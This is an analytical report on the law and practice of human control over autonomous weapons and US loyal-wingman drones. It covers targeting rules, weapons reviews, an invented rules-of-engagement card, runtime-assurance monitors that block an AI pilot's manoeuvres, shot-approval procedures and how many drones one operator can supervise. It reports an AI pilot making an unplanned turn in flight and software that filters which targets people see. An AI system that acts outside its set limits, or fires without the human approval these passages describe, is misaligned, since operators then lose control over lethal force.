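Three rules of the law of war matter most here. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon and time, giving a warning where possible, and calling off the attack if the facts change. According to SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm research institute, nobody disputes that the law of war covers autonomous weapons, but how it applies to them is partly unclear or disputed.

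| Rule | What software can do | What needs a person's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Match a hull, radar signal or engine sound to a known military type, and check a no-strike list | Whether the enemy's use of a building makes it a military objective, or whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting |
| Proportionality | Estimate the blast and count the people it can detect nearby | What destroying the target is worth at this point in the campaign, and whether the civilian harm would be excessive |
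| Precautions | Compare routes, times and weapons, keep watching, and abort | Whether to warn civilians, wait or attack something else instead |

The Sanremo handbook has a targeting checklist of 11 steps, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions. Some steps only require looking something up, such as whether the ROE permit the attack or the target is on a no-strike list. Others require judging whether destroying the target would offer a definite military advantage "in current circumstances", or whether another target would offer the same advantage with less risk to civilians. Software could calculate an answer, but only from values that people gave it earlier. Those values can become outdated within hours, as when a bridge loses almost all its military importance because the enemy's tanks have already crossed it.

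Commanders can avoid the hardest of these judgments by setting a stricter rule than the law does. Cole and colleagues note that commanders may forbid any attack in which collateral damage is foreseeable. For a machine, this could become an order not to fire if anyone is within a set distance of the target. Sensors can check that, although they may miss someone under a roof. The rule will prevent some lawful attacks, but that seems reasonable if it means a machine doesn't have to weigh lives against military advantage.

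Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a set of guidelines for Ukraine's forces, is stricter than American policy. It calls for meaningful human control over the choice of target and the moment of attack. It also recommends using autonomous systems only where the level of civilian presence is known, continuous monitoring is possible and a person can intervene. The last condition would rule out many of the places where autonomy is most useful, because armed forces often want it for when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

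### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under a comparable policy. Directive 3000.09 adds legal reviews at the two approval points for autonomous weapons.

A weapon that passes a weapons review can still be used unlawfully. In an example from Schmitt (2013), a rifle is a lawful weapon, but shooting a civilian with it is unlawful. Biological weapons, by contrast, are unlawful even against enemy soldiers. A review can therefore establish that a drone is lawful for attacking warships in open water, but ROE and commanders still have to prevent an unlawful attack in a crowded harbour.

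An autonomous weapon is harder to review than a rifle because part of the decision to attack is in its software. Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) that a meaningful review depends on whether reviewers can reasonably predict, explain and trace the system's behaviour. They would need to see how it performs with damaged sensors, decoys and unfamiliar civilian traffic, as well as in clear weather at a test range. If an update changes how the software recognises targets, test results from the old version may no longer be good evidence.

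Mako sometimes describes the standard as showing that a system behaves reliably "in some or all circumstances". In Article 36, the treaty uses that phrase for circumstances in which a weapon's use would be *prohibited*. A drone that works reliably in some circumstances could still be unlawful in many others. A useful review identifies the circumstances in which use would be unlawful, so that commanders can write them into the weapon's limits.

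### From an order to six limits

A human lookout could start with little more than a commander's order to protect a port from enemy boats, but a drone's crew has to turn that order into at least six settings before the drone can search for targets by itself.

The first limit is the permitted area. The crew needs one boundary for where the drone may fly and often a smaller one for where it may fire. The Sanremo handbook has rules on entering areas and enforcing zones, but the boundary stays fixed even if a ferry changes course and enters the area. The crew also sets a time window, which should be short enough that what the commander knew at launch is still roughly true when the window closes.

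The next limit is the target list. ROE can name a hostile force and leave people to recognise its members, but software needs types or individual targets that its sensors can recognise. In 2013 Schmitt wrote that no country was contemplating weapons that would hunt without limits such as an area or a kind of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) now warns of a trend towards looser constraints on where forces use autonomous weapons and against what targets.

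The fourth setting is the identification threshold, or how sure the system must be. The Sanremo handbook lets drafters require visual identification or a specified combination of other methods, including thermal imaging, radio identification and a target's track and behaviour. Software usually gives a score instead, and the same score can mean different things in different places. If ten of the 1,000 boats in an area are hostile, a classifier that recognises 99 percent of the hostile boats and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag about ten of each, so half its alarms would be false.

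If the drone needed two sensors to agree, and the second had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, only about 1 percent of the alarms would be false. But a camera and a thermal imager on the same drone do not make independent mistakes if one decoy with the right shape and a warm engine can fool both. The crew therefore has to set the threshold for a particular stretch of water as well as for the machine.

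Abort conditions define when the drone must stop an attack it has already started. They could include losing track of the target, a civilian coming too close or an order from the operator. The crew also needs to know the last moment an abort will work, because some weapons cannot turn away after release.

Finally, the crew decides when the machine must request permission. A retained rule is a good model. The drone can find and follow a boat, but it cannot fire until a named person activates that permission. If no answer comes, the drone should treat this as a refusal. Geneva Call recommends that an autonomous system that loses communication switch to a safe mode, such as returning to base, shutting down or disabling itself.

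### An invented card for a patrol drone

Rules of engagement (ROE) cards summarize soldiers' rules in plain language. The card below is invented. It is for the crew of an armed drone aircraft that protects a port in wartime from uncrewed boats full of explosives. Most of its lines also correspond to a setting in the software.

| Item | Invented order |
|---|---|
| Area | Patrol inside Box A. Fire only inside Box B, which excludes the fishing harbour and 2 km around it. |
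| Time | Authority to fire runs from 04:00 to 06:00 unless the port commander renews it. |
| Targets | Enemy uncrewed attack boats of two listed types. Never crewed vessels or people. |
| Identification | The radar track and the camera image must both match a listed type. |
| Civilians | Do not fire if a person or another vessel is within 300 m of the target. |
| When to ask | Send the image to the watch officer before every shot. Approval covers one boat and lapses after 60 seconds. No answer means no. |
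| Abort | Stop if the officer orders it, the track breaks, the sensors disagree or any limit above no longer holds. |
| Lost link | Do not fire. Leave Box B and return to base. |
| Self-defence | Turn away and jam. Do not fire to save the drone. |

At 04:40 the drone detects a fast boat inside Box B. Both sensors match it to a listed type, nobody is aboard and the nearest other vessel is 900 m away. The watch officer approves the shot. Before the drone fires, a trawler comes out of the fog 250 m from the target, and the drone aborts. Once the trawler has moved away, the drone must request approval again. The card works well in this case because the sensors can measure everything that matters.

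Half an hour later, the enemy steers a captured fishing boat full of explosives towards a tanker by remote control. The officer can see that the wheelhouse is empty and that the boat ignores radio calls, and might reasonably conclude that an attack is imminent. But the boat is not a listed type, so the drone cannot fire even if the officer approves. The officer could use a gun on the quay in self-defence, or request a longer target list, which would probably arrive too late. Adding "any boat on a collision course" to the list would cover this attack, but also a fishing boat whose skipper had fallen asleep.

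The card can also allow an attack it should prevent. Suppose friendly sailors have captured one of the enemy's attack boats and are towing it home on a 400-metre line. An attack on the boat would meet every measurable condition on the card, and only an officer who had heard about the capture would refuse it.

### Self-defence with nobody aboard

Under the American standing rules of engagement, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their unit. They may respond to a hostile act, such as an attack, or to demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. This right belongs to the commander, and it is unclear from the released text whether a lone drone counts as a unit. A commander could probably treat an attack on a military drone as a hostile act, since the term includes force against US forces, but that alone would not permit the drone to shoot back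 without an order.

The Sanremo handbook suggests more restraint. It treats protecting property as self-defence when damage to the property would endanger people. For other property, drafters choose whether to prohibit force, allow only non-deadly force or allow deadly force. If they do not specify, the default is restrictive, and a drone with nobody aboard may not fire just to save itself. A loyal wingman that shields a pilot from missiles is different, because losing it could endanger the pilot.

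The question matters most in peacetime and in crises, because once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American units can attack it without waiting for a hostile act. Under Directive 3000.09, some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles do not need senior review, but this exemption does not authorise anyone to fire them.

Recognising hostile intent is also difficult to program. The Sanremo handbook lists possible signs, including aiming a weapon, closing to firing range and illuminating a target with radar, but warns that no checklist is conclusive, and the American rules contain a similar warning. A pilot may have to fire before the signs are clear because waiting could be fatal. If a drone waits, at most a machine is lost, so it makes sense to require clearer evidence before it fires or to forbid it to fire in its own defence. The main drawback is that an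 enemy may learn that it can destroy drones at little risk.

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy RQ-4A Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz, raising the question of how much force the loss of an unmanned aircraft justifies. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States said it was in international airspace. President Trump prepared strikes on Iranian targets but called them off. He wrote on Twitter the next day that a general had expected the strikes to kill 150 people, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

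Under the standing rules, a unit may use force in self-defence only while the attacker continues its hostile acts or still shows hostile intent. The drone was already gone, so the strikes would not have been ordinary unit self-defence. They would have needed a broader justification, such as national self-defence against more attacks, and a decision at the highest level.

Trump's use of "proportionate" does not quite match either legal meaning of the word. In attacks, proportionality compares expected harm to civilians with military advantage, and Trump did not say how many of the 150 were civilians. In self-defence, it limits force to what is needed to deal with the threat. Neither rule sets how many human lives a drone is worth. The decision is better evidence of how one president valued an uncrewed aircraft than of what the law allows. Iran also seems to have distinguished between crewed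 and uncrewed aircraft, since one of its commanders said his forces had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American aircraft nearby.

### Software that keeps an AI pilot within bounds

Some of the limits on the invented card concern only where the drone is and how it moves. Engineers can enforce these with runtime assurance, a separate layer of software that checks an AI pilot during flight. In a typical design, the AI proposes a manoeuvre and a monitor checks whether it would take the aircraft past a boundary, below a minimum height or too close to another aircraft. If so, the monitor blocks the manoeuvre and a backup routine takes over, for example by turning the aircraft back. The monitor and the backup are simple enough to test much more thoroughly than the AI.

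Mako describes a version of this in Hivemind, an AI pilot made by Shield AI. Several independent monitors are supposed to keep the aircraft inside its limits even when conditions deteriorate or an unexpected threat appears, and the system keeps logs that legal reviewers can examine. Anduril's Lattice breaks an operator's broad instructions into tasks for a team of drones. According to Mako, the AI in both systems only proposes actions and does not authorise lethal force by itself. These accounts describe the developers' designs, and Mako cites no independent test of how well the monitors work.

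Mako calls both systems "human-on-the-loop", but if neither can fire until a person approves, the person is in the loop for the shot. A reviewer should check whether the software prevents each system from firing without that approval.

Runtime assurance is part of what Mako calls "compliance by design", which means building legal limits into a weapon from the start instead of relying on the operator to prevent violations later. This should work well for boundaries and altitudes. It is much less convincing for distinction and proportionality, because no simple monitor can check whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees. If the AI misidentifies the truck, a monitor that receives only the AI's label will not catch the mistake. The monitor can still prevent an attack outside the permitted area, which limits the damage from such a mistake.

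In February 2026 a YFQ-44A switched between Hivemind and Lattice in flight and completed the same mission tasks under both. This is evidence that the Air Force can swap one company's software for another's. Mako presents it as a concrete demonstration of how developers can support compliance with the law of war, but it is weaker evidence of that, because the tasks, as Mako describes them, did not show that either program could tell a civilian from a combatant. A lawyer would also have to review both programs and the switch between them.

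Mako does not assume that these designs will comply with the law. Operators may trust the software too much, and they need sustained training. A company's proprietary algorithms are difficult to validate for a battlefield full of jamming, and legal reviewers may not get to see enough of how they work. A sequel, the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*, argues that developers have considerable influence over the review because their software largely determines whether anyone can show that a weapon behaves predictably.

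In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) agree that it makes sense to consider the law at the design stage, but they worry that states will rely too heavily on industry to make military AI lawful. For instance, a company can build a geofence, but it cannot know where civilians will be on the day of an attack. The armed force has to supply that information and check that the limits still match it.

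## Loyal wingmen: how a pilot authorises a drone to fire

The pilot directing a loyal wingman may also be flying a fighter, and may have only seconds to decide whether the drone should fire. Before its CCA programme had formally begun, the US Air Force promised that a human would decide whether to take each shot. It has been much less specific about who makes that decision, what that person sees and how long the approval lasts.

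### From "live, live, die" to the present rule

The best-known description of the procedure comes from a Pentagon briefing, apparently in late 2022. Brig. Gen. Joseph Kunkel imagined an airman giving a drone an order like "live, live, die", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*. In other words, the drone would present three possible targets, and the airman would tell it to spare the first two and destroy the third.

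Maj. Gen. R. Scott Jobe, who spoke at the same briefing, expected the person authorising the drone to fire to be flying near it, at least at first, and to mark the target on a screen or press a button. Jobe compared the drone to an extension of the fighter's own weapons bay. The drone would take off, land, keep formation and choose its route by itself. Jobe also thought some non-kinetic attacks might need a person's approval because they could go as badly wrong as a missile strike. Directive 3000.09 does not require such approval.

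Jobe called this arrangement "on the loop" at one point and "in or on the loop" at another. By the usual definitions, the airman is in the loop, because the drone does nothing to a target until someone marks it. The drone would also be a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, since the airman selects individual aircraft. But a fourth aircraft could arrive after the airman has given the order. To stay semi-autonomous, the drone would have to treat any unmarked aircraft as if it had been marked "live".

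These were early ideas, and the Air Force had not yet chosen the cockpit controls. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger works on these aircraft at Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter units for war. According to Aerospace America, he told a conference in 2026 that software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but that operators still confirm that the target is hostile and authorise the weapon's release.

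After the July missile test, the U.S. Air Force added that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". In that statement, the Air Force promised more than operator approval of each shot, but did not explain how an operator could keep control if an enemy jammed the link.

Borger cited Directive 3000.09 as the reason people must stay in control of lethal decisions, but the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. The Air Force could therefore relax its own rule for a later version of the drone by taking that version through the senior review.

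### One engagement, from order to missile

The Air Force does not appear to have published the full procedure, but its tests and statements cover most of the steps. Suppose an F-22 pilot is leading one YFQ-44A Fury in a war.

The pilot starts by giving the drone a broad task, such as patrolling an area ahead of the formation. Much of the detail would come from a plan that staff prepared before take-off. In September 2026 the US Navy tested this kind of planning with an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that often stands in for newer drones. Staff wrote a plan for what the drone should do and when, sent it to the drone and watched it carry out the plan, according to *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026). To make changes in flight, the pilot needs controls in the cockpit. An F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20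 over Nevada in October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Software-defined radios on both aircraft provided the link, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

The drone's software then works out how to do the task, without the pilot approving each turn. Flight autonomy handles basic flying, such as getting to the patrol area. Mission autonomy, which can come from a different company, determines how the drone searches the area or approaches another aircraft.

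When a sensor detects an aircraft, software creates a track, a running record of the aircraft's position and movement, and shares it with the fighter. The pilot must decide whether the track is hostile. At long range, the pilot will probably see only a symbol on a display, not the aircraft. If only the drone's sensors have detected the aircraft, the pilot is checking the drone's conclusion against the same drone's data. The check is more reliable if the F-22's radar or another aircraft can confirm the track.

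The last step is approval, which can come at two points. In a statement quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), Anduril's Mark Shushnar said that for the July shot, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. In this version, the operator approves the attack and the software then carries out the steps that lead to the launch. The Air Force's test pilots at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida have put the approval later. According to Aerospace America, they require the software to request permission before it takes a simulated shot.

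The difference matters if the drone needs time to get into range. Suppose the pilot orders an attack and the drone takes 90 seconds to reach a good firing position. In that time, the target could turn for home or a friendly aircraft could cross behind it. If the pilot has to approve the shot again just before launch, they can take this into account. Otherwise, they have to notice the change and cancel the order. But a second approval takes time, and the request could arrive while the pilot is evading a missile. One compromise would be an approval that lapses after a set time or when the track is lost. The Air Force's statement that the drone works "within pilot-defined parameters" is compatible with all three designs.

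### Who holds control

The person giving these orders does not have to be a fighter pilot. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, a 2024 study by a professor and three serving colonels, compares the options in three imagined air campaigns against an equally strong enemy. It weighs "tactical responsiveness" (how fast the drones can react to events around them) against "operational effectiveness" (how well they serve the campaign as a whole). The table follows the study's main distinctions, but some of the weaknesses are inferences from its scenarios.

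| Who holds control | Best suited to | Gain | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilot | Hunting enemy aircraft, attacking air defences, searching an area for mobile targets | Reacts at once to what happens near the formation | Already busy, and sees only part of the campaign |
| Crew of a radar aircraft | Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | Has a wide picture and can coordinate drones with ships and ground-based defences | The enemy will try hard to shoot the aircraft down |
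| Command centre | Planned attacks on supply lines and shipping | Sees the whole campaign and can move drones to where they matter most | Slower to notice a sudden change, and dependent on long-distance links |
| Controller with ground troops | Attacks close to friendly soldiers | Knows the situation on the ground | Sees little beyond it, and would need new procedures |

In one of the study's examples, two F-35s with four drones each meet more enemy fighters than expected. The flight leader orders the drones to jam and harass the enemy while the two crewed jets pull back and consult a radar aircraft or the command centre. The leader can do this quickly only by choosing from tasks that planners have already prepared. Even then, the pilot has to absorb a lot of information. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey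 warned in December that this load could overwhelm operators.

The study's argument for central control is also reasonable. Most of the planning for air operations already happens in command centres, and a centre could send drones to escort a salvo of cruise missiles without using any fighter pilots. I expect central control to be more attractive when the target is fixed and the plan is unlikely to change before the drones arrive.

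The fifth option, a ground station, gets little attention in the study, but the Air Force already uses one. Its crews can plan and run Fury flights from a ruggedised laptop, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force deploys YFQ-44A Fury combat drone with experimental unit*. The laptop can move with a unit between small airfields, which makes it harder to find than a fixed control centre. Its operator can see the fight only through what arrives over the link.

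### Handing over control

Control of a drone may have to pass to someone else during a mission. In another of CSIS's examples, a command post learns that an enemy squadron is about to attack an important support aircraft hundreds of miles from a group of F-35s. The command post reassigns the F-35s' drones to defend that aircraft, and the F-35s continue their mission at greater risk. The study explains why a commander might do this but does not set out a procedure.

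A handover procedure would have to cover the authority to fire as well as the flying. Suppose the F-35 pilot marked a track for attack 20 seconds before the command post took over the drone. The new controller may not know why the pilot considered the track hostile, or that the pilot was about to change the order. The safest rule would cancel every pending approval at the handover, so that the new controller has to select the target again. This would delay the attack by a few seconds, and sometimes lose the chance to fire, but nobody would be responsible for an attack they had not considered.

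The drone also needs a rule for whose orders to follow when the first controller has given up control and the second has not yet confirmed. It could continue its last task, without permission to fire, until the second controller confirms. Leaving both controllers in charge would be worse, because one could order an attack that the other had just refused.

### What the 2026 tests showed

During a flight in February, a Fury switched from Hivemind to Anduril's own software. Aerospace America's account of the flight mentions no weapon, so there was apparently no release for a pilot to authorise. A pilot would need to know which program is running, because the two could respond to the same order with different manoeuvres.

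Using simulated weapons, Eglin's test pilots flew an F-15E and an F-16 with two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets that stand in for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), in a long-range fight against two opponents. The main aim was to study the pilots' workload and how well they understood what the drones were doing. The pilots presumably authorised the drones' simulated shots, though this isn't explicit in the account.

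The July shot was the first by an American CCA. It showed that the software could pass an operator's order to a real missile, and that the missile would leave the aircraft. It was weaker evidence that the software can find targets. The target was digital, and although New Atlas credits the Fury's software with seeking it out, Shushnar describes the software as taking in an existing track. Because the missile was inert and the target was only data, the test also can't show whether the drone would have hit an aircraft that was trying to escape.

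New Atlas reports that the operator who authorised the shot was on the ground, but the Air Force and Anduril do not say where the operator was. There is no public evidence that a pilot in a nearby fighter gave the order.

An F-22 pilot directed the drone during the October flight, but no missile launch was reported. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated combat tasks the drone performed, or what software it used, according to Airforce Technology. It is also unclear whether the pilot approved a simulated shot. The Air Force called the flight a demonstration of "airborne tactical control", which does not by itself include the right to fire.

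General Atomics makes the other drone in the programme, the YFQ-42A Vengeance. One crashed in the California desert, and the type was grounded for about a month before flights resumed in May, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports. In November a Vengeance launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, which helps to keep the aircraft hard to detect on radar. The target was again digital, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), which announced the test, does not disclose who authorised the launch.

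Exercise Emerald Flag, planned for December in Florida, should be a harder test. Both types of drone are to join F-16s, F-22s and F-35s in a mission against airborne threats. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) describes it as the first live demonstration of a complete CCA kill chain. Under the plan, a pilot or another authorised operator would choose the target and assign the attack to either a crewed fighter or a drone.

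Two drones of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for the exercise, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. An officer from the unit testing them had said in September that the Air Force had not yet used CCAs in a large force "for real". The Air Force does not appear to have announced any results, or who approved any shots, by early December.

Australian and Turkish drones have fired at physical targets. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone launched two Turkish-made missiles, one of them at a target drone. Later that month an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, made by Boeing, hit a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. These tests are better evidence than the American ones that a wingman's missile can reach a real aircraft. Trevithick's account does not cover who controlled the drones or approved the shots, so the tests add little evidence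 about how firing is authorised.

### The unit and the manuals

The Air Force has less time than usual to turn these tests into doctrine. Borger said a traditional aircraft can take 15 to 20 years to go from design to first fielding, compared with less than three years from design to initial production for the CCA. The service wants more than 150 first-generation CCAs before the end of the decade and has asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal year 2027.

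The Experimental Operations Unit, which the Air Force activated at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in June 2025, is responsible for much of the work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’* describes one idea the unit might explore. Each pilot would manage a handful of drones that disrupt enemy air defences, so that crewed jets could get through behind them.

The service has designated the unit to develop concepts for using CCAs. In spring 2026 its members flew the Fury without relying on test pilots or engineers to control it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. They loaded and unloaded weapons and gave the drone its tasks on the ground and in flight, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). In June the unit also led CCA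 experiments with the Australian MQ-28 at an exercise in the Northern Mariana Islands, according to Tran's *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*.

In July the unit took Furies to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to develop operating procedures. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes how its members practised refuelling the drones, loading inert missiles and relaunching, and flew them alongside crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios. The Air Force's independent testers collected data there that could inform fielding decisions much earlier than usual, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Letting ordinary crews use the drones this early should expose impractical procedures before anyone writes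 them into a manual. Published accounts contain much more detail about servicing and launching the aircraft than about the decision to fire.

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying operations manuals for CCAs, and Air Force headquarters is changing its general flying rules to accommodate these aircraft. A test pilot who reviewed the drafts argued in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that they do not teach operators the important skill of judging whether a drone that does something surprising is "smart or broken".

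### Unexpected but correct

Traditional aircraft manuals treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction. This makes sense for an autopilot, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. The software in a CCA may find a solution that nobody wrote down, and the test pilot worries that crews who reject every surprise will lose much of the software's benefit. For example, a wingman that suddenly leaves formation might be distracting an enemy who is about to shoot at the pilot.

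The test pilot proposes an "agent manual" for everyone who supervises such software, whatever aircraft it flies. The Air Force already has manuals for missions that involve many types of aircraft, such as flight testing and moving patients. The agent manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, because that can differ from how hard they are for people. For example, software trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to an area of another shape. Before a flight, the crew would compare what the software is likely to encounter with what it encountered in training. The manual would express the risk as a probability and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

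The proposal also covers routine changes, such as the closure of one corner of a patrol area. A human pilot would adjust the route, but the software might take a shortcut to cover more ground. This could be clever or dangerous, depending on whether the shortcut stays inside the permitted area. With a common manual, crews could diagnose the behaviour once and share the answer across every aircraft that uses the software.

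A test pilot writing in War on the Rocks rejects three alternatives. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the drones, but crews know better what is useful in combat. An instruction in aircraft manuals to expect the unexpected would be too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, but it is the wrong place for rules about individual functions of an aircraft.

The test pilot's own experience is a good reason to keep treating surprises as faults. On the first live flight with the software core on one of these aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and speed inside a marked area, but it made an inappropriate turn. The pilot ordered a heading that the team had planned in advance, partly to reduce the risk of a collision. The outcome could have been much worse if the pilot had waited to find out whether the turn was a good decision.

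Other aircraft also rely on the drone being predictable. Its operator might understand an odd manoeuvre, but the pilot of a nearby tanker would not have the same information. Officials at the 2026 conference were also concerned that an enemy might spoof communications and that crews may struggle to find out why a "black-box" model acted as it did. If crews get used to surprises, they may take longer to notice that an enemy is interfering with the drone.

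Neither side is right in every situation, as a calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that a surprising action is a fault, *F* the expected harm from letting a fault continue, and *S* the harm from stopping a correct action. The operator should step in when *p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently when *p* > *S* / (*F* + *S*).

On a training flight near other aircraft, letting a fault continue might be 100 times as harmful as stopping a good manoeuvre. The operator should then step in if the chance of a fault is above about 1 percent. If the drone is shielding the pilot from an attack, stopping a good manoeuvre could be as harmful as letting a fault continue, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent. These ratios are invented, but they suggest that crews should tolerate surprises much more in some kinds of combat than in peacetime.

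*p* is hard to estimate. Test flights on a range can show how often the software makes mistakes there, but an enemy will create conditions the tests did not include. A pilot also can't do this calculation during a fight, so the manual would have to turn it into simple rules beforehand. One rule could be that the pilot steps in whenever the drone comes within a set distance of another aircraft, and otherwise lets it continue as long as it stays inside its area. Runtime assurance could enforce some of these limits automatically.

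Weapons need a stricter rule. The test pilot expects that software might one day fly the whole mission from engine start to landing, "except for target selection and weapon employment". If a drone prepares to fire at an aircraft that nobody has selected, the operator should stop the drone and treat its action as a fault, even if the aircraft turns out to be hostile, because the Air Force's promise requires a person to have made the decision.

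## How many machines one person can supervise

An operator can stop a drone from firing at the wrong aircraft only if they notice the mistake in time. A rule that a person must approve or watch each attack therefore depends on that person having enough time and attention to catch mistakes. An officer with one request to review can compare the image with data from other sensors and ask a colleague, but an officer with 20 requests waiting could approve them all without checking and still comply with the rule.

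### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of machines one person can effectively operate at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use equivalent versions of this formula:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

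Neglect time is how long a machine can be expected to work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. In those 60 seconds the operator can deal with four other drones, so the limit is five drones per operator.

Each drone in this example takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20 percent of the operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich call this share "robot attention demand". This measure is useful for loyal wingmen because the pilot also has an aircraft to fly. A pilot who could spare half their attention could manage two of these drones instead of five.

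The formula assumes that the machines are identical and independent, and that the operator attends to each one as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, drop the last assumption by adding waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the wait averages 15 seconds, the limit in the example falls from five drones to three. Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. Waits also tend to grow with the number of drones, so an average wait measured with four drones may be far too low for 20.

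Even the upper limit depends on the operator knowing the machine well. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. It found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can manage, and that the overestimate grows as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. An operator who checks a drone every 30 seconds when it needs help only every 60 has less time for other drones.

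For an armed drone, neglect time also depends on what the drone is doing. A wingman might hold formation for 20 minutes without help. But if it attacks unless someone objects within 30 seconds, and a proper check takes 15 seconds, the operator can't look away for more than 15 seconds unless an alarm calls them back. The formula then gives a limit of two drones per operator, regardless of how well they fly.

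### Fifty proposals in ten minutes

A similar limit applies to approving targets. Suppose 50 drones each propose one target within ten minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each proposal. One person would need nearly 17 minutes to judge them all, so 20 proposals would still be waiting after ten minutes.

Two people could finish within the ten minutes, but they would be busy for 83 percent of that time. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying below that level would take three people, and even they could fall behind if the proposals arrived in bunches. If one person received ten at once, the last would wait three minutes before anyone looked at it, and the target might have moved by then.

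| Way out | Effect on the 50 proposals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add people | Three people judge about 17 each | More staff and communications, and a need to coordinate decisions about the same target |
| Approve groups | Five decisions cover ten targets each | A bus among nine army trucks may get through, because nobody has to consider each vehicle |
| Check less | One person spends 12 seconds on each | Doubtful cases suffer most, because they need the most time |
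| Let software filter | One person sees only the 30 that software ranks highest | The person can't correct a mistake in what the software leaves out |
| Let requests lapse | One person judges 30, and the other 20 count as refused | Forces lose some lawful attacks, and the operator may feel pressure to hurry |

War on the Rocks (2026) uses the term "triage trap" for the danger that software will show a commander a single "best" target and filter out the alternatives. A commander who does see several plausible targets may still favour the wrong one because the software recommends it.

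Letting requests lapse also keeps the full 20-second check without adding staff, but it does not let software choose which proposals a person sees. It seems the best default for attacks that can wait. It would be a poor rule for defending a ship against missiles, because the crew could die if a request were refused by default.

### Four drones, then a hundred

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that attacked air defences on a schedule. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced them to change the plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

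Counting the time drones spent waiting for attention cut the estimated number one person could manage by 36 to 67 percent in the busier session. The reduction was 36 percent even with the most automated software. In that session, 72 percent of the waiting time occurred because people had not noticed that a drone needed them.

One version of the software was meant to help by highlighting busy periods ahead and suggesting changes to the schedule, but it made things worse. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The participants also sat at a workstation and had no aircraft of their own to fly, so a fighter pilot would probably have less attention to spare. The Air Force studied pilots' workload in real cockpits during Eglin's test flights with two XQ-58s, but it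 does not appear to have published the measurements.

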